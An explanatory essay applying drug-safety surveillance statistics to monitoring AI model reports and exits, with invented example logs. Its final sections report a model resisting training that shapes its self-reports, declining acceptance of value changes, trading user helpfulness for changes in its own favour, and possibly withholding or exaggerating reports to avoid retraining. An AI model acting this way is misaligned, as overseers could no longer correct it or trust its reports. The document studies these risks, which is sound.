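The invented developer's 12 deception reports would have arrived over weeks or months, and ideally the developer would notice the problem before the twelfth. The threshold of an ordinary statistical test is valid for only one look at the data, so the developer can't use it to recalculate the ratio every day and raise an alert once the ratio passes it.

### Why daily checks cause false alerts

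Reports arrive unevenly, so even a harmless pair of task and reason will sometimes get unusually many reports in a week. An analyst who checks the pair once, on a date chosen in advance, will probably miss that week, but daily checks will catch it and raise a false alert if the pair is above the threshold on any single day.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports simulations of a survey experiment in which nothing had any effect, with the results tested after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. An ordinary test with a 5% chance of a false alert on any single check raised at least one in about 35% of the simulations. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) points out that the chance of a false alert approaches 100% if the checks never stop.

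A sequential test has a stricter threshold, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alert below a limit such as 5%, however often anyone checks the data. In the same simulations, a sequential test kept the false alert rate under 5%. But the stricter threshold means the test needs more evidence to detect an effect. When the researchers reanalysed a survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers, they found 24 of 27 possible effects with ordinary intervals and 20 with sequential ones.

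### Testing whether a group files too many reports

Three of the researchers behind aggregated individual reporting had already worked out a way to test such reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, consider a database of complaints about one system, such as a vaccine or a lender's algorithm, and ask whether the system harms some groups more than others. For each group, they test this null hypothesis (the assumption that an alert rejects):

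Group's share of reports < β × group's share of the population

The operator chooses β. If β is 2, a group triggers an alert only when the evidence shows that its share of reports is more than double its share of the population. The test requires population shares, so it resembles the rate ratio more than the PRR. In the invented log, negotiation messages make up 0.2% of conversations and 1.2% of deception reports, so their share of reports is six times their share of conversations.

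Dai and colleagues offer two ways to run the test. The sequential Z-test counts the group's reports and raises an alert when the count reaches:

t × β × p + C × √(2.07 × t × ln[k × (2 + log₂ t)² ÷ α])

Here t is the total number of reports so far, p is the group's share of the population, k is the number of groups, and α is the permitted chance of any false alert. The part before the plus sign is the number of reports the group would file if its share of reports were exactly β times p. The rest is a margin for chance, which grows more slowly than the number of reports. With C set to ½, the guarantee is exact. Setting C to √(βp(1 − βp)) gives faster alerts, but the guarantee becomes approximate, and the operator should require a minimum number of reports.

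The other method treats the evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets, before each report arrives, that it will come from the group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports is exactly β times p, and unfavourable if it is lower. The chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is then at most one in 20, so a gambler who does so has found good evidence against the null hypothesis. The test tracks the logarithm of the winnings:

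New score = old score + ln[1 + λ × (x − βp)]

The value of x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. An alert follows when the score reaches ln(k ÷ α). After each report, the test adjusts the next bet:

New λ = old λ + 2.22 × z ÷ (1 + the sum of all z² so far), where z = (x − βp) ÷ [1 + λ × (x − βp)]

The result has to stay between 0 and 1. Bets therefore grow when the group keeps appearing and shrink when it doesn't.

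Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, β is 2 and λ stays at 0.5 (the figures here are invented). Each report from the group multiplies the winnings by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies them by 0.9. If the group files 20% of reports, the winnings stay level on average. If the group files 40%, the winnings double about every ten reports. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on false alerts, the gambler needs 290 dollars to trigger an alert, which takes about 80 reports at the 40% rate.

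Both thresholds include k because the operator tests many groups. This is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alert equally among the groups.

### From extra reports to extra harm

A group can file too many reports because it suffers more harm or because its members report more readily. Dai and colleagues separate the two with a short derivation. A group's reports per person equal its harmful events per person multiplied by its reports per harmful event. Dividing each of these by the average for the whole population gives:

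Over-representation in reports = relative risk × relative reporting

If the test shows that a group's over-representation is at least β, and the group files at most b times the average number of reports per harmful event, its relative risk must be at least β ÷ b. In Dai and colleagues' example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

The operator can't determine b from reports alone, so the bound is only as reliable as their estimate of b. In the invented log, negotiation conversations produce twice as many reports of every kind. If that is because negotiators complain more readily, b is 2, and an alert at a β of 2 would show only that their risk is at least average. The developer would need an alert at a β of 3 to conclude that the risk is at least 1.5 times the average.

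### Replaying the myocarditis reports

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and estimated each group's share of vaccinated people from government figures. They allowed a 10% chance of any false alert. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first.

| β | Approximate Z-test | Exact Z-test | Betting test |
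|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 34 reports (22 February 2021) | 69 (28 March) | 61 (23 March) |
| 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 74 (31 March) | 69 (28 March) |
| 3.0 | 70 (30 March) | 111 (20 April) | 80 (5 April) |

The tests flagged boys aged 12 to 17 between 8 May and 6 June. Regulators did not authorise vaccination for ages 12 to 15 until May, so the tests could hardly have flagged them earlier.

The replay shows that a few dozen reports can be enough to identify the affected group once somebody suspects a particular side effect. It doesn't show that the tests would have discovered myocarditis, because the researchers chose that event with hindsight. Dai and colleagues suggest that case studies published in early 2021 could have prompted researchers to test for it. A search across thousands of event terms would have needed a much stricter threshold.

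### What happens when people report the wrong thing

A second experiment used 2019 data on American mortgages, in which journalists had already found racial disparities. Dai and colleagues divided about 183,000 applicants rejected by three large lenders into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a rejection as harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income. The data included no complaints, so they simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, 90% of applicants with healthy debt levels reported their rejection, but only 10% of those with the worst levels did. In the second, everyone reported. The third reversed the first, so most complaints came from people whose rejection was easier to justify.

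The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test's first alert and, in brackets, the true relative risk of the group it flagged.

| β | Harmed applicants report most | Everyone reports | Harmed applicants report least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
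| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The flagged groups were at higher risk, even when the reporting was perverse. The approximate Z-test was faster but less reliable. In one setting, with a β of 1.6 and perverse reporting, it raised an alert after 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the betting test 11 to 26 times slower. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and testing again at higher values, which doesn't weaken the guarantee.

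The experiment also suggests that a b of 1.25 can be too low. Even when every rejected applicant reported, one group filed 2.3 times the average number of reports per harmful rejection, because many of its members reported rejections that didn't count as harm. Users of AI models will also complain about behaviour that a reviewer would consider correct.

### The test for vaccine safety

The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink, which checks electronic health records every week, uses the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula for rare events, where c is the observed count and e is the expected count:

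Statistic = c × ln(c ÷ e) − (c − e)

If c is no higher than e, the statistic is zero. Otherwise it measures how much better the most likely size of excess explains the observed count than no excess does. A test from the 1940s required the analyst to specify the size of the excess in advance, and its results depended heavily on that guess.

For the 12 deception reports against an expected four, the statistic is 12 × ln 3 − 8, or 5.2. The test raises an alert when the statistic reaches a critical value, which depends on how long the monitoring will last. For a 5% chance of a false alert, Kulldorff and Silva give a critical value of 3.47 if monitoring ends when the expected count reaches 10, and 3.63 if it ends at 20. The deception pair's statistic exceeds both. If its reports had arrived steadily at three times the expected rate, the ninth report would have triggered the alert.

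The single recipe report scores 2.9 against an expected count of 0.02. That would trigger an alert in a very short monitoring period that ends at an expected count of one, where the critical value is 2.85. Kulldorff and Silva prevent such alerts by requiring a minimum of three to six reports. This also helps to detect real problems, because alerts from one or two reports no longer use up any of the permitted 5% chance of a false alert, so the critical value can be lower. With monitoring up to an expected count of 20, a minimum of three reports raises the chance of detecting a doubled risk from 92.1% to 93.6%, and the average alert comes slightly sooner.

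These critical values apply only if the pair was chosen before monitoring began, but the deception pair was picked because it stood out among 200,000. Suppose its true rate is three times the expected rate and a gambler bets on exactly that. With a 5% limit on false alerts, the gambler needs about seven reports to raise an alert if this is the only pair tested, 18 if it is one of 100, and 36 if it is one of 200,000. Dai and colleagues found that correcting for 29 groups caused only a modest delay, but searching a developer's whole log means testing far more pairs. It would be more practical to choose perhaps 100 pairs with the IC or EBGM and then run sequential tests on new reports only.

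Counts may also change after a test. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* explains that an analyst can add late reports at the next check without causing extra false alerts. Reports that are later removed are a problem because they may already have triggered an alert. A developer that removes duplicates only weekly should therefore test after the clean-up.

### Problems that start later

MaxSPRT adds up all the evidence since monitoring began, so a long quiet period can delay an alert about a new problem. Suppose reports of deception in negotiation normally arrive once a week, and after a year at that rate they jump to three a week. If monitoring is set to end when the expected count reaches 100, MaxSPRT takes 12 weeks from the jump to raise an alert.

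A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart largely avoids this delay by discarding evidence that everything is normal. Each week, the developer updates a score and resets it to zero if it becomes negative:

New score = old score + c × ln r − (r − 1) × e

Here c is the week's count, e is the normal weekly count and r is the increase the developer wants to detect, as a multiple of e. With e set to 1 and r set to 3, a week with one report lowers the score by 0.9, and a week with three raises it by 1.3. If the score starts at zero and an alert requires a score of 4, three reports a week trigger the alert in the fourth week.

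A CUSUM chart that runs forever will eventually raise a false alert, so the developer can only control how often this happens. With a threshold of 4, false alerts on one chart are at least 55 weeks apart on average, but a developer with 1,000 such charts could still average up to 18 a week. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to streams of conversations with a model, and warns that a developer may have to rebuild the baseline after a real change.

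CUSUM charts are also useful to outsiders, who may not know when a model changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that a provider can update a model without changing the name customers use to call it.

### Choosing a baseline for a new model version

An error in the expected count can cause more false alerts than repeated checking does. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) studied swine flu vaccination in American health records. They chose 93 outcomes that the vaccine shouldn't cause, such as a bruised toe, and tested monthly whether these were more common after vaccination than in the previous year.

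| Method | False alerts with the previous year as baseline |
|---|---|
| Ordinary repeated test | 28.0% |
| MaxSPRT | 18.3% |
| MaxSPRT with a correction for errors in the baseline | 5.4% |

Schuemie and colleagues estimated the correction from the harmless outcomes. When they instead compared the same patients at different times, even the ordinary test raised false alerts for only 4.3% of outcomes.

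A predecessor's past record is the less reliable kind of baseline for a new model version. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial at the Vaccine Safety Datalink in which such a baseline made an older whooping cough vaccine appear to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had found the opposite. Recorded seizures had been rising, probably because data collection had improved. A more prominent feedback button could make a new model version look worse in the same way.

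*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applies betting-style tests to posts on ChatGPT's Reddit forum. The operator can restart the tests when a new model comes out. A test for growth in posts about therapy would have raised its first alert on 29 October 2024, more than five months after the release of GPT-4o and about six months before OpenAI withdrew the flattering update. The alert depended on up-to-date categories, because tests that used the categories from March 2023 never raised one.

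The weeks after a release are also a poor baseline. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, the forum received about 700 posts a day, up from its usual 125. Over 27% of these posts expressed frustration with the new version, objected to the removal of GPT-4o or reported missing conversations. Complaints about losing the old model are weak evidence of how the new one behaves, so they need their own event code.

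### Running old and new versions side by side

The best baseline is the old version running at the same time, with users assigned at random to one or the other. Software companies call this a canary test. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix sends a small share of its traffic to new software and compares the results with those from a copy of the old version. Engineers had been checking ordinary tests repeatedly to catch faults early, so Netflix switched to sequential tests, which remain valid when checked repeatedly.

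If the new version handles 10% of conversations and is no worse than the old one, about 10% of model reports of deception should concern it. A betting test can check whether its share is higher. The table shows roughly how long an alert takes if the new version produces three times as many deception reports per conversation. The figures are invented and assume a 5% limit on false alerts and bets chosen for exactly this threefold rate.

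| New version's share of conversations | Deception reports before an alert | Of these, from the new version | Time needed, compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 240 | 7 | 20 times as long |
| 10% | 32 | 8 | 2.4 times as long |
| 50% | 23 | 17 | The same |

Releasing a new version to a small share of users exposes fewer people to a problem but takes longer to reveal it. Reducing the share from 50% to 10% more than halves the number of reports about the new version, but reducing it further to 1% mostly adds delay. A 1% stage can catch common or very severe failures, but a week without signs of trouble at that stage is weak evidence that there are no rare ones.

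In a staged rollout, the new version's share might rise from 1% to 10% and then to 50%. The test can continue through all the stages if it compares each report with the share at the time of the conversation, since a user may complain a week later, when the share has changed. The developer should also assign each account to a single version and, as in screening, count each user only once. If paying customers receive the new version first, users are no longer assigned at random, and the developer should compare those customers only with paying customers who still have the old version.

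A sequential test that finds no difference could run indefinitely, so Lindon and colleagues also stop the test once the data show that any difference is too small to matter. A developer could require this result, rather than just the absence of an alert, before expanding the rollout.

A developer can also compare model versions without waiting for reports. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a betting test that detects differences in toxicity scores between two models' answers to the same prompts. The researchers fine-tuned three small models to remove their safety training. For Llama 3 8B, one of the three, the test detected even the most subtly altered versions almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 answers. False alerts stayed below 5%. Such a test can find only problems that the prompts provoke and the scoring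 covers, so it complements user reports.

Richter and colleagues also let the operator set a tolerance for small changes. Without one, a test with millions of conversations would detect trivial differences, because every new version differs somewhat from the last. Some of the variation isn't due to the new version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. Before a release, a developer could assign two random groups of users to the old version and run the whole system on them. If the system raises more alerts than the chosen limit allows, something is wrong with the test or the data.

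### Balancing speed against false alerts

Allowing a lower chance of a false alert means waiting for more reports. If the new version handles 10% of conversations and the excess is again threefold, an alert takes about 17 reports when the developer accepts a 20% chance of a false alert, 32 at 5% and 50 at 1%.

The right limit depends on what the developer will do next. Pausing a rollout causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so a 20% limit may be reasonable for a serious problem. Withdrawing a version that people already rely on is more disruptive and might justify a 1% limit. A developer can apply both limits to the same score, using the first to decide when to pause and the second to decide when to withdraw. The CDC similarly recommended a pause in the use of RotaShield while it gathered more evidence.

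## Reporting biases that create or hide alerts

Sequential tests limit false alerts due to chance, but they can't distinguish a change in a model's behaviour from a change in reporting. A news story, a new feedback button or a round of training can alter what reaches the log, and the ratio may then change even if the model behaves as before.

The two-by-two table helps to show which changes matter. Let A, B, C and D be the shares of actual problems that become reports in cells a, b, c and d. Then:

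Observed ROR = true ROR × (A × D) ÷ (B × C)

If people who negotiate report every kind of problem twice as readily, A and B both double and the ROR stays the same. The same holds if users start to report deception twice as readily in every task, because A and C both double. Reporting bias changes the ROR only when readiness to report depends on the particular combination of task and reason. The observed rate ratio is more vulnerable to reporting bias. It equals the true rate ratio times A ÷ C, so it would double in the first case.

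### Problems that nobody reports

Most drug side effects are never reported to a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had entered the voluntary reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not been reported. In general practice, 95% of all reactions and 80% of the more serious ones went unreported, but in hospitals the figure was 95% even for serious reactions.

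If 94% of cases were missing from every cell of the table, the counts would shrink but the ratio would stay the same. The losses are probably uneven, though. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, doctors and patients reported a median of about 15% of cases, compared with 6% for side effects in general. The studies differ in other ways too, but if people report one drug-reaction pair 2.5 times as readily as everything else, its ROR becomes 2.5 times as high without any extra harm.

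*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Similarly, users of AI models may not report a wrong answer because they don't know it was wrong or don't think a complaint is worth the trouble. When the model is the reporter, its reporting depends instead on its instructions and training, which a developer can change quickly.

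### Publicity

News coverage followed New Zealand's switch to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. According to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, reports to the national monitoring centre rose from an average of six a month to about 26 after print stories and to 79 during four months of television coverage.

Users can also report more problems after a change that doesn't affect how a product works. When the maker of the thyroid drug Eltroxin moved production to another country, the tablets' colour, size and taste changed, but the hormone in them stayed the same. According to *The Nocebo Effect*, New Zealand had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years, and then more than 1,400 in 18 months. A developer that redesigns its app or renames a model could see a similar rise in complaints even if the model itself hasn't changed.

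*Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* shows how an analyst can check for this. Panic attacks appeared in 6.7 of every 10,000 reports on semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, in 2018–2022, and in 42.0 of every 10,000 in 2023–2024, when a European safety review attracted attention. The odds that a report mentioned panic attacks rose about sixfold for semaglutide and threefold for dulaglutide, a related drug, but showed no clear change for empagliflozin, which works differently. *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* calls such a spread to similar drugs the ripple effect. Before July 2023, semaglutide's adjusted ROR was only 1.38 against dulaglutide and 1.14 against empagliflozin, and neither was statistically significant.

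A developer can copy both checks by recalculating the ratio from reports that predate the story and by looking at similar tasks the story didn't mention. But publicity often follows a real fault. Users posted about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 because the model had changed, and an analysis restricted to earlier reports would have excluded that evidence.

Official warnings don't always lead to more reports. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) studied 100 drugs that had FDA alerts. For 43 of them, they also picked a sham alert date five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least half in the short term for seven drugs after the real alert, and for seven after the sham. They conclude that FDA alerts have no significant effect on most reporting.

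The sham date is an imperfect comparison, however. In the longer version of the test, the four quarters after the sham date are the four quarters before the real alert, when a build-up of reports may have prompted the FDA to act. That could explain why reports of the side effects named in the alerts rose by a median of 59% after the sham date and fell by 5% after the real one. The study is good evidence that a routine notice rarely causes a large increase in reports, but it provides little evidence about the effect of television or social media.

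### The weeks after a launch

In 1984 Weber found that British reports of reactions to seven anti-inflammatory drugs peaked around the end of the drugs' second year on the market and then declined. Doctors reported fewer mild reactions, while reports of serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, stayed fairly constant. At the time, British guidelines asked doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for two years, which may explain the timing of the peak.

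Later studies have mostly failed to find this pattern. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, found that FDA reports on 62 drugs (334,984 in total) generally rose for about nine months and then levelled off. Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, found five patterns among 15 drugs, none identical to Weber's. *Diverging Safety Signals* found the effect for one of three spinal muscular atrophy treatments.

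Raw counts can hide people's greater readiness to report just after a launch, because the number of patients usually grows afterwards. For five of the seven drugs that Arora and colleagues adjusted for sales, reports per unit sold fell in the second year. An early peak can also occur because side effects really are more frequent then. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* used surveillance that covered every patient on the drug iguratimod, so it didn't depend on anyone's readiness to report. Side effects were still most frequent just after the launch, and they declined after the manufacturer introduced safety measures.

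With AI models, a surge of complaints can come within days, because millions of people may receive a new version at once. The ChatGPT forum on Reddit had such a surge when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Suppose mild complaints double the total number of reports about a new version in its first month, while severe problems produce as many reports as usual. Each severe event's share of the reports would then halve, and so would its proportional reporting ratio (PRR). The surge would hide severe problems just when the developer most needs to find them. It is therefore better to compare versions at the same number of days after release and to calculate separate ratios for severe events.

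A change in reporting rules can also produce what looks like a surge in problems. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes a rise in German reports on ADHD medicines between 2017 and 2018 to European legislation that changed companies' duty to forward reports of non-serious reactions. A developer should mark on its charts the date of every change to its feedback buttons, exit rules and complaint forms.

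### Why people chose the task

A patient's illness, rather than the drug prescribed for it, may cause the event that the patient reports. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* acknowledges that people with diabetes or treatment-resistant obesity may have a higher risk of mental distress whatever drug they take. A related problem, channelling, arises when doctors steer the patients who are hardest to treat towards a particular drug, much as a developer might send the hardest requests to its strongest model.

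Suppose a business in the invented log has built sales software on the model, and its customers often want to mislead people, whatever the task. The software accounts for 300 of the 400 reports about negotiation messages.

| Invented reports | Deception in negotiation messages | Deception in all other tasks | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the sales software | 11 of 300 (3.7%) | 110 of 3,000 (3.7%) | 1.0 |
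| Everywhere else | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 878 of 96,600 (0.9%) | 1.1 |
| All together | 12 of 400 (3.0%) | 988 of 99,600 (1.0%) | 3.0 |

The excess disappears in both groups. The developer should look at the sales software and its customers, because negotiation itself isn't the cause. Confounding can also hide a problem, for example if unusually honest customers do most of the negotiating.

A model may exit a harmless task because it resembles a harmful one. Ensign and colleagues found that models sometimes left harmless role-play, and suggest that this may be because role-play often accompanies jailbreaks. If so, a reviewer who sees unusually many exits from role-play would have to check whether those conversations actually involved jailbreak attempts.

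### A flood that hides an excess

Publicity about one task can hide the same problem in another. Suppose a video shows the model helping people write fake reviews, and users file 9,000 deception reports about that task. In negotiation, 12 out of 400 reports are still about deception.

| Measure (invented data) | Before the video | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100,000 | 109,000 |
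| All reports of deception | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deception reports in negotiation | 4.0 | 36.7 |
| PRR for negotiation | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| Rate ratio for negotiation | 6.1 | 0.6 |

Negotiation now appears to produce a third of the usual share of deception reports. It would need 74 such reports to pass Evans and colleagues' rule, up from nine before the video. Shrinkage doesn't help, because the expected count has risen.

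The rate ratio also fails here, because the surge in complaints has raised the rate in the comparison tasks. A surge of unrelated complaints within the same task would not have affected the ratio. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* warns of a similar effect with weight-loss drugs, where media attention may inflate the ratios of older products and make problems with newer ones harder to see.

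The simplest remedy is to find the task that contributes the most reports of each event and recalculate the other ratios without it. If the developer leaves out fake reviews, the PRR for negotiation returns to about 3.0. When the extra reports are spread over many tasks, the developer can leave out the weeks after the video instead. It can also compare the rate of deception reports in negotiation with the category's past rate, since it is still six per 100,000 conversations.

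### When and how a model can exit

Exit rates can depend on details unrelated to the conversation, such as the order and wording of the options. On 59 neutral messages, the small model Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B chose to leave 59% of the time when Ensign and colleagues listed leaving first, and 11% when they listed staying first. An analyst can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred position varied between messages, and Qwen2.5-7B's changed when the researchers reworded the question.

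Rewording mostly raised or lowered a model's exit rate without much affecting which kinds of conversation it left, so the ratios between tasks should stay roughly the same. Changing the method is a bigger problem, because the exit tool, the set phrase and the direct question led models to leave different conversations. Ensign and colleagues could not explain why. Even moving the direct question into the model's standing instructions changed the pattern. Counts from different methods therefore aren't directly comparable.

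The direct question produces false exits mainly in particular tasks. A model that has been translating a user's messages may treat the question as another text to translate. If the user forgot to attach a document, the model may mistake the question for the document. Such errors accounted for 1,852 exits by Qwen2.5-7B and would make exits from translation and proofreading look more common than they are. Asking the model to confirm its choice caught three of these errors, or 166 if it could reason first, so the researchers removed the false exits with a separate classifier.

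In Ensign and colleagues' test, exits rose up to fourfold after replies by another model. The same could happen in a product when someone resumes an old conversation after an upgrade. A new version could show a burst of exits for this reason alone, so a developer should mark conversations that contain replies from more than one model and check whether the excess remains without them.

If a model may exit only as a last resort, some reasons for exiting will almost never appear in the exit log. Anthropic used automated graders to judge the tone of about 40,000 Claude.ai conversations with Claude Opus 5 and found negative affect (apparent frustration or distress) in 3.8%. Of the negative conversations, 94.1% involved failure at a task, such as repeated errors that the user had to correct. Only 4.4% involved abusive users and 1.5% requests for illegal content, the two situations for which Anthropic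 mainly designed the exit tool. Even if Claude left every conversation in those two groups, the exit log would cover only about 6% of the negative conversations.

Tasks that people mostly do in products without an exit tool will have few exits, so the developer should compare tasks only within products that have the tool and the same rules for using it. In long conversations, a model may also lose track of the instruction that describes the tool. Comparing conversations of similar length would reduce this problem.

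Safety classifiers can intervene before the model can exit. On FrontierBench, a test of difficult technical tasks, classifiers blocked 5% of requests to Opus 5, and the older Opus 4.8 took over. For Claude Fable 5, they flagged 42% of requests, across 26% of attempts. Ordinary users presumably trigger the classifiers less often, but a report filed against one model may still be about another.

Comparisons between versions become less accurate when the log attributes a predecessor's replies to the new version. If the new version produces some problem three times as often as its predecessor, but the predecessor handles 26% of the conversations logged under the new version's name, the measured ratio falls from 3.0 to about 2.5. The classifiers also intervene mainly in dangerous conversations, so exits will be missing where the developer would most expect them. The log should name the model that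 wrote each reply and record every classifier intervention as a separate event.

### Many copies of one witness

Suppose a model exits conversations with 12 different users because each asked for help with a lie. The exits are good evidence that 12 people made such requests, but much weaker evidence that the requests were bad enough to justify leaving, because the same model made that judgement each time.

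Anthropic's interviews with Opus 5 show how closely copies of a model can agree. Automated interviewers asked it each of 41 questions about 25 times, varying their style and follow-up questions. Another model scored the consistency of Opus 5's positions at 7.56 out of 10, where 8 means essentially the same position every time.

Dependence of this kind doesn't move the ratio, but it makes the interval around it too narrow. Survey statisticians use a standard correction:

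Effective number of reports = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent reports to 1 for copies. With a ρ of 0.1, the 12 deception reports are equivalent to 5.7 independent ones, and the interval for the ROR widens from 1.7–5.5 to about 1.3–7.1. With a ρ of 0.5, they are equivalent to fewer than two, and the interval widens to 0.7–13. Nobody has published a value of ρ for model exits, so a developer should check whether an alert holds across a range of values.

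A second model from the same developer provides only limited independent evidence. Anthropic had its models choose between pairs of realistic tasks, and the rankings of Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 agreed closely, with a score of 0.88. At least 80% of the 50 tasks that Opus 5 most avoided were also in the bottom tenth for each of the other models tested. People who read the conversations, or users who complained about them, provide better independent evidence.

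### How training can remove the report and leave the problem

Exits interrupt users, so developers have a motive to reduce them. Ensign and colleagues warn that training a model to be helpful may suppress signs of distress that would otherwise lead to an exit. This problem has no close equivalent in drug safety, because manufacturers can't train patients to stop reporting side effects.

Suppose all 12 deception reports in the invented log were exits, and the developer responds to the alert by training the model to stay in such conversations. Over the next period, the category has three deception reports, and its PRR falls from 3.0 to about 0.8. The log would look the same whether the model had learned to talk users out of lying or now wrote the lies for them.

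An intervention can also suppress exits by accident. Ensign and colleagues directly asked the three versions of Qwen3-8B with suppressed refusals whether they wanted to leave. Two chose to leave less often than the original, although the requests were just as harmful. The researchers suspect that the examples used to suppress refusals include many situations that would also make a model leave. In interviews, the altered models tended to describe themselves as tools that provide information and to defer to the user's choices.

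Similar doubts apply to a model's reports about its own situation. In the automated interviews, 96.9% of Opus 5's responses cautioned that its reports about itself were unreliable, and 74.1% added that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic also held three longer interviews in which Opus 5 could read internal documents and question a researcher. In at least two of them, it said that it would not consent to training that directly shapes its self-reports. It also raised the concern that measures to reduce expressions of distress during training might not change the underlying state. After reading a draft of the system card, it asked Anthropic to take its concern about self-reports more seriously.

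Anthropic replies that the concern is valid, but that a model raising it isn't evidence that training has distorted the model's answers. Opus 5 may have seen more discussion of the problem in its training data. Anthropic also accepts that broader training will shape self-reports even when nobody targets them. It would like to understand self-reports better, but notes that methods for examining a model's internals have uncertainties too.

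Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to the positive answers. Training data that can teach a model to doubt its self-reports can also teach it to sound satisfied. A caution that appears in 97% of responses can't help an analyst decide which responses to doubt.

Developers can use other measurements to check whether self-reports are missing something. Opus 5 rated its circumstances at an average of 4.66 on a seven-point scale, the highest of any model Anthropic measured. But it also showed negative affect in 3.8% of Claude.ai conversations, the highest share among current models, ahead of 3.1% for Opus 4.8. Both differences are small, and a model's view of its circumstances isn't the same as the tone of its conversations. Still, a developer that tracked only the self-ratings would have missed the increase in negative affect.

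A model's views can also drift unintentionally. Anthropic put a fixed set of questions to versions of Opus 5 saved during training. The model's acceptance of training and of changes to its values fell from 7.4 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. The share of answers that leaned against Anthropic's right to create it rose from 0% to 18% and was 9% at release. Anthropic says it doesn't train for either view and doesn't know what caused the changes, though they seemed to accompany general shifts in the model's tone. Exit rates could drift in the same way, and a developer might mistake the drift for a change in users' behaviour.

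The choice of which version to release also affects reports. If a developer always picks the candidate with the fewest exits, it selects for models that report less, even if exits play no part in training.

The safest way to reduce reports is to remove their causes. In one training transcript, Opus 5 worked on a probability problem with two defensible answers and changed its answer 30 times, with outbursts of frustration in between. Rewriting the problem removes the reason for the outbursts, whereas penalising them may improve the developer's statistics just as much but leaves the next model with the same ambiguous problem.

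A developer can guard against suppression by keeping exits, objections and self-reports out of training rewards and out of the criteria for choosing a release. Complete separation is probably impossible because almost any training affects how a model talks about itself, so the developer should also score what the old and new versions do in the same conversations. If exits fall but the new version complies with more harmful requests, or graders see as much distress as before, the training has probably suppressed the reports. In one interview, Opus 5 pointed out that all its feedback channels run through Anthropic. Giving an outside evaluator the raw counts would make it harder for any developer to suppress reports unnoticed.

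### Reports made for effect

A model that predicts its reports will lead to changes may have an incentive to exaggerate or withhold them. For example, it might exit more often to get a task withdrawn, or stay silent to avoid retraining. No published evidence shows a model manipulating an exit log, but some of the conditions for it exist.

Anthropic had models choose between being more helpful to users, by varying amounts, and a change in their own favour, such as a say in how their successors are developed. Opus 5 chose the change in 41% of these trades, more often than any other model tested. In an earlier version of the test, the changes would have involved harm to users. Opus 5 reasoned that it could safely pick the change because it would refuse to cause the harm anyway, so Anthropic had to rewrite the instructions. The model was clearly considering the consequences of its answer, though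 this isn't deception.

Distrust could lead a model to report less. In the interviews with saved versions of Opus 5, the version from before the final stages of training readily expressed trust in the process, while later versions were neutral or distrustful and gave detailed reasons for caution. However, Anthropic checked 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and generally saw no sign of deliberate underperformance that would have affected the results. This is mildly reassuring about strategic behaviour, although a model has different incentives in a capability test than when its exits are logged.

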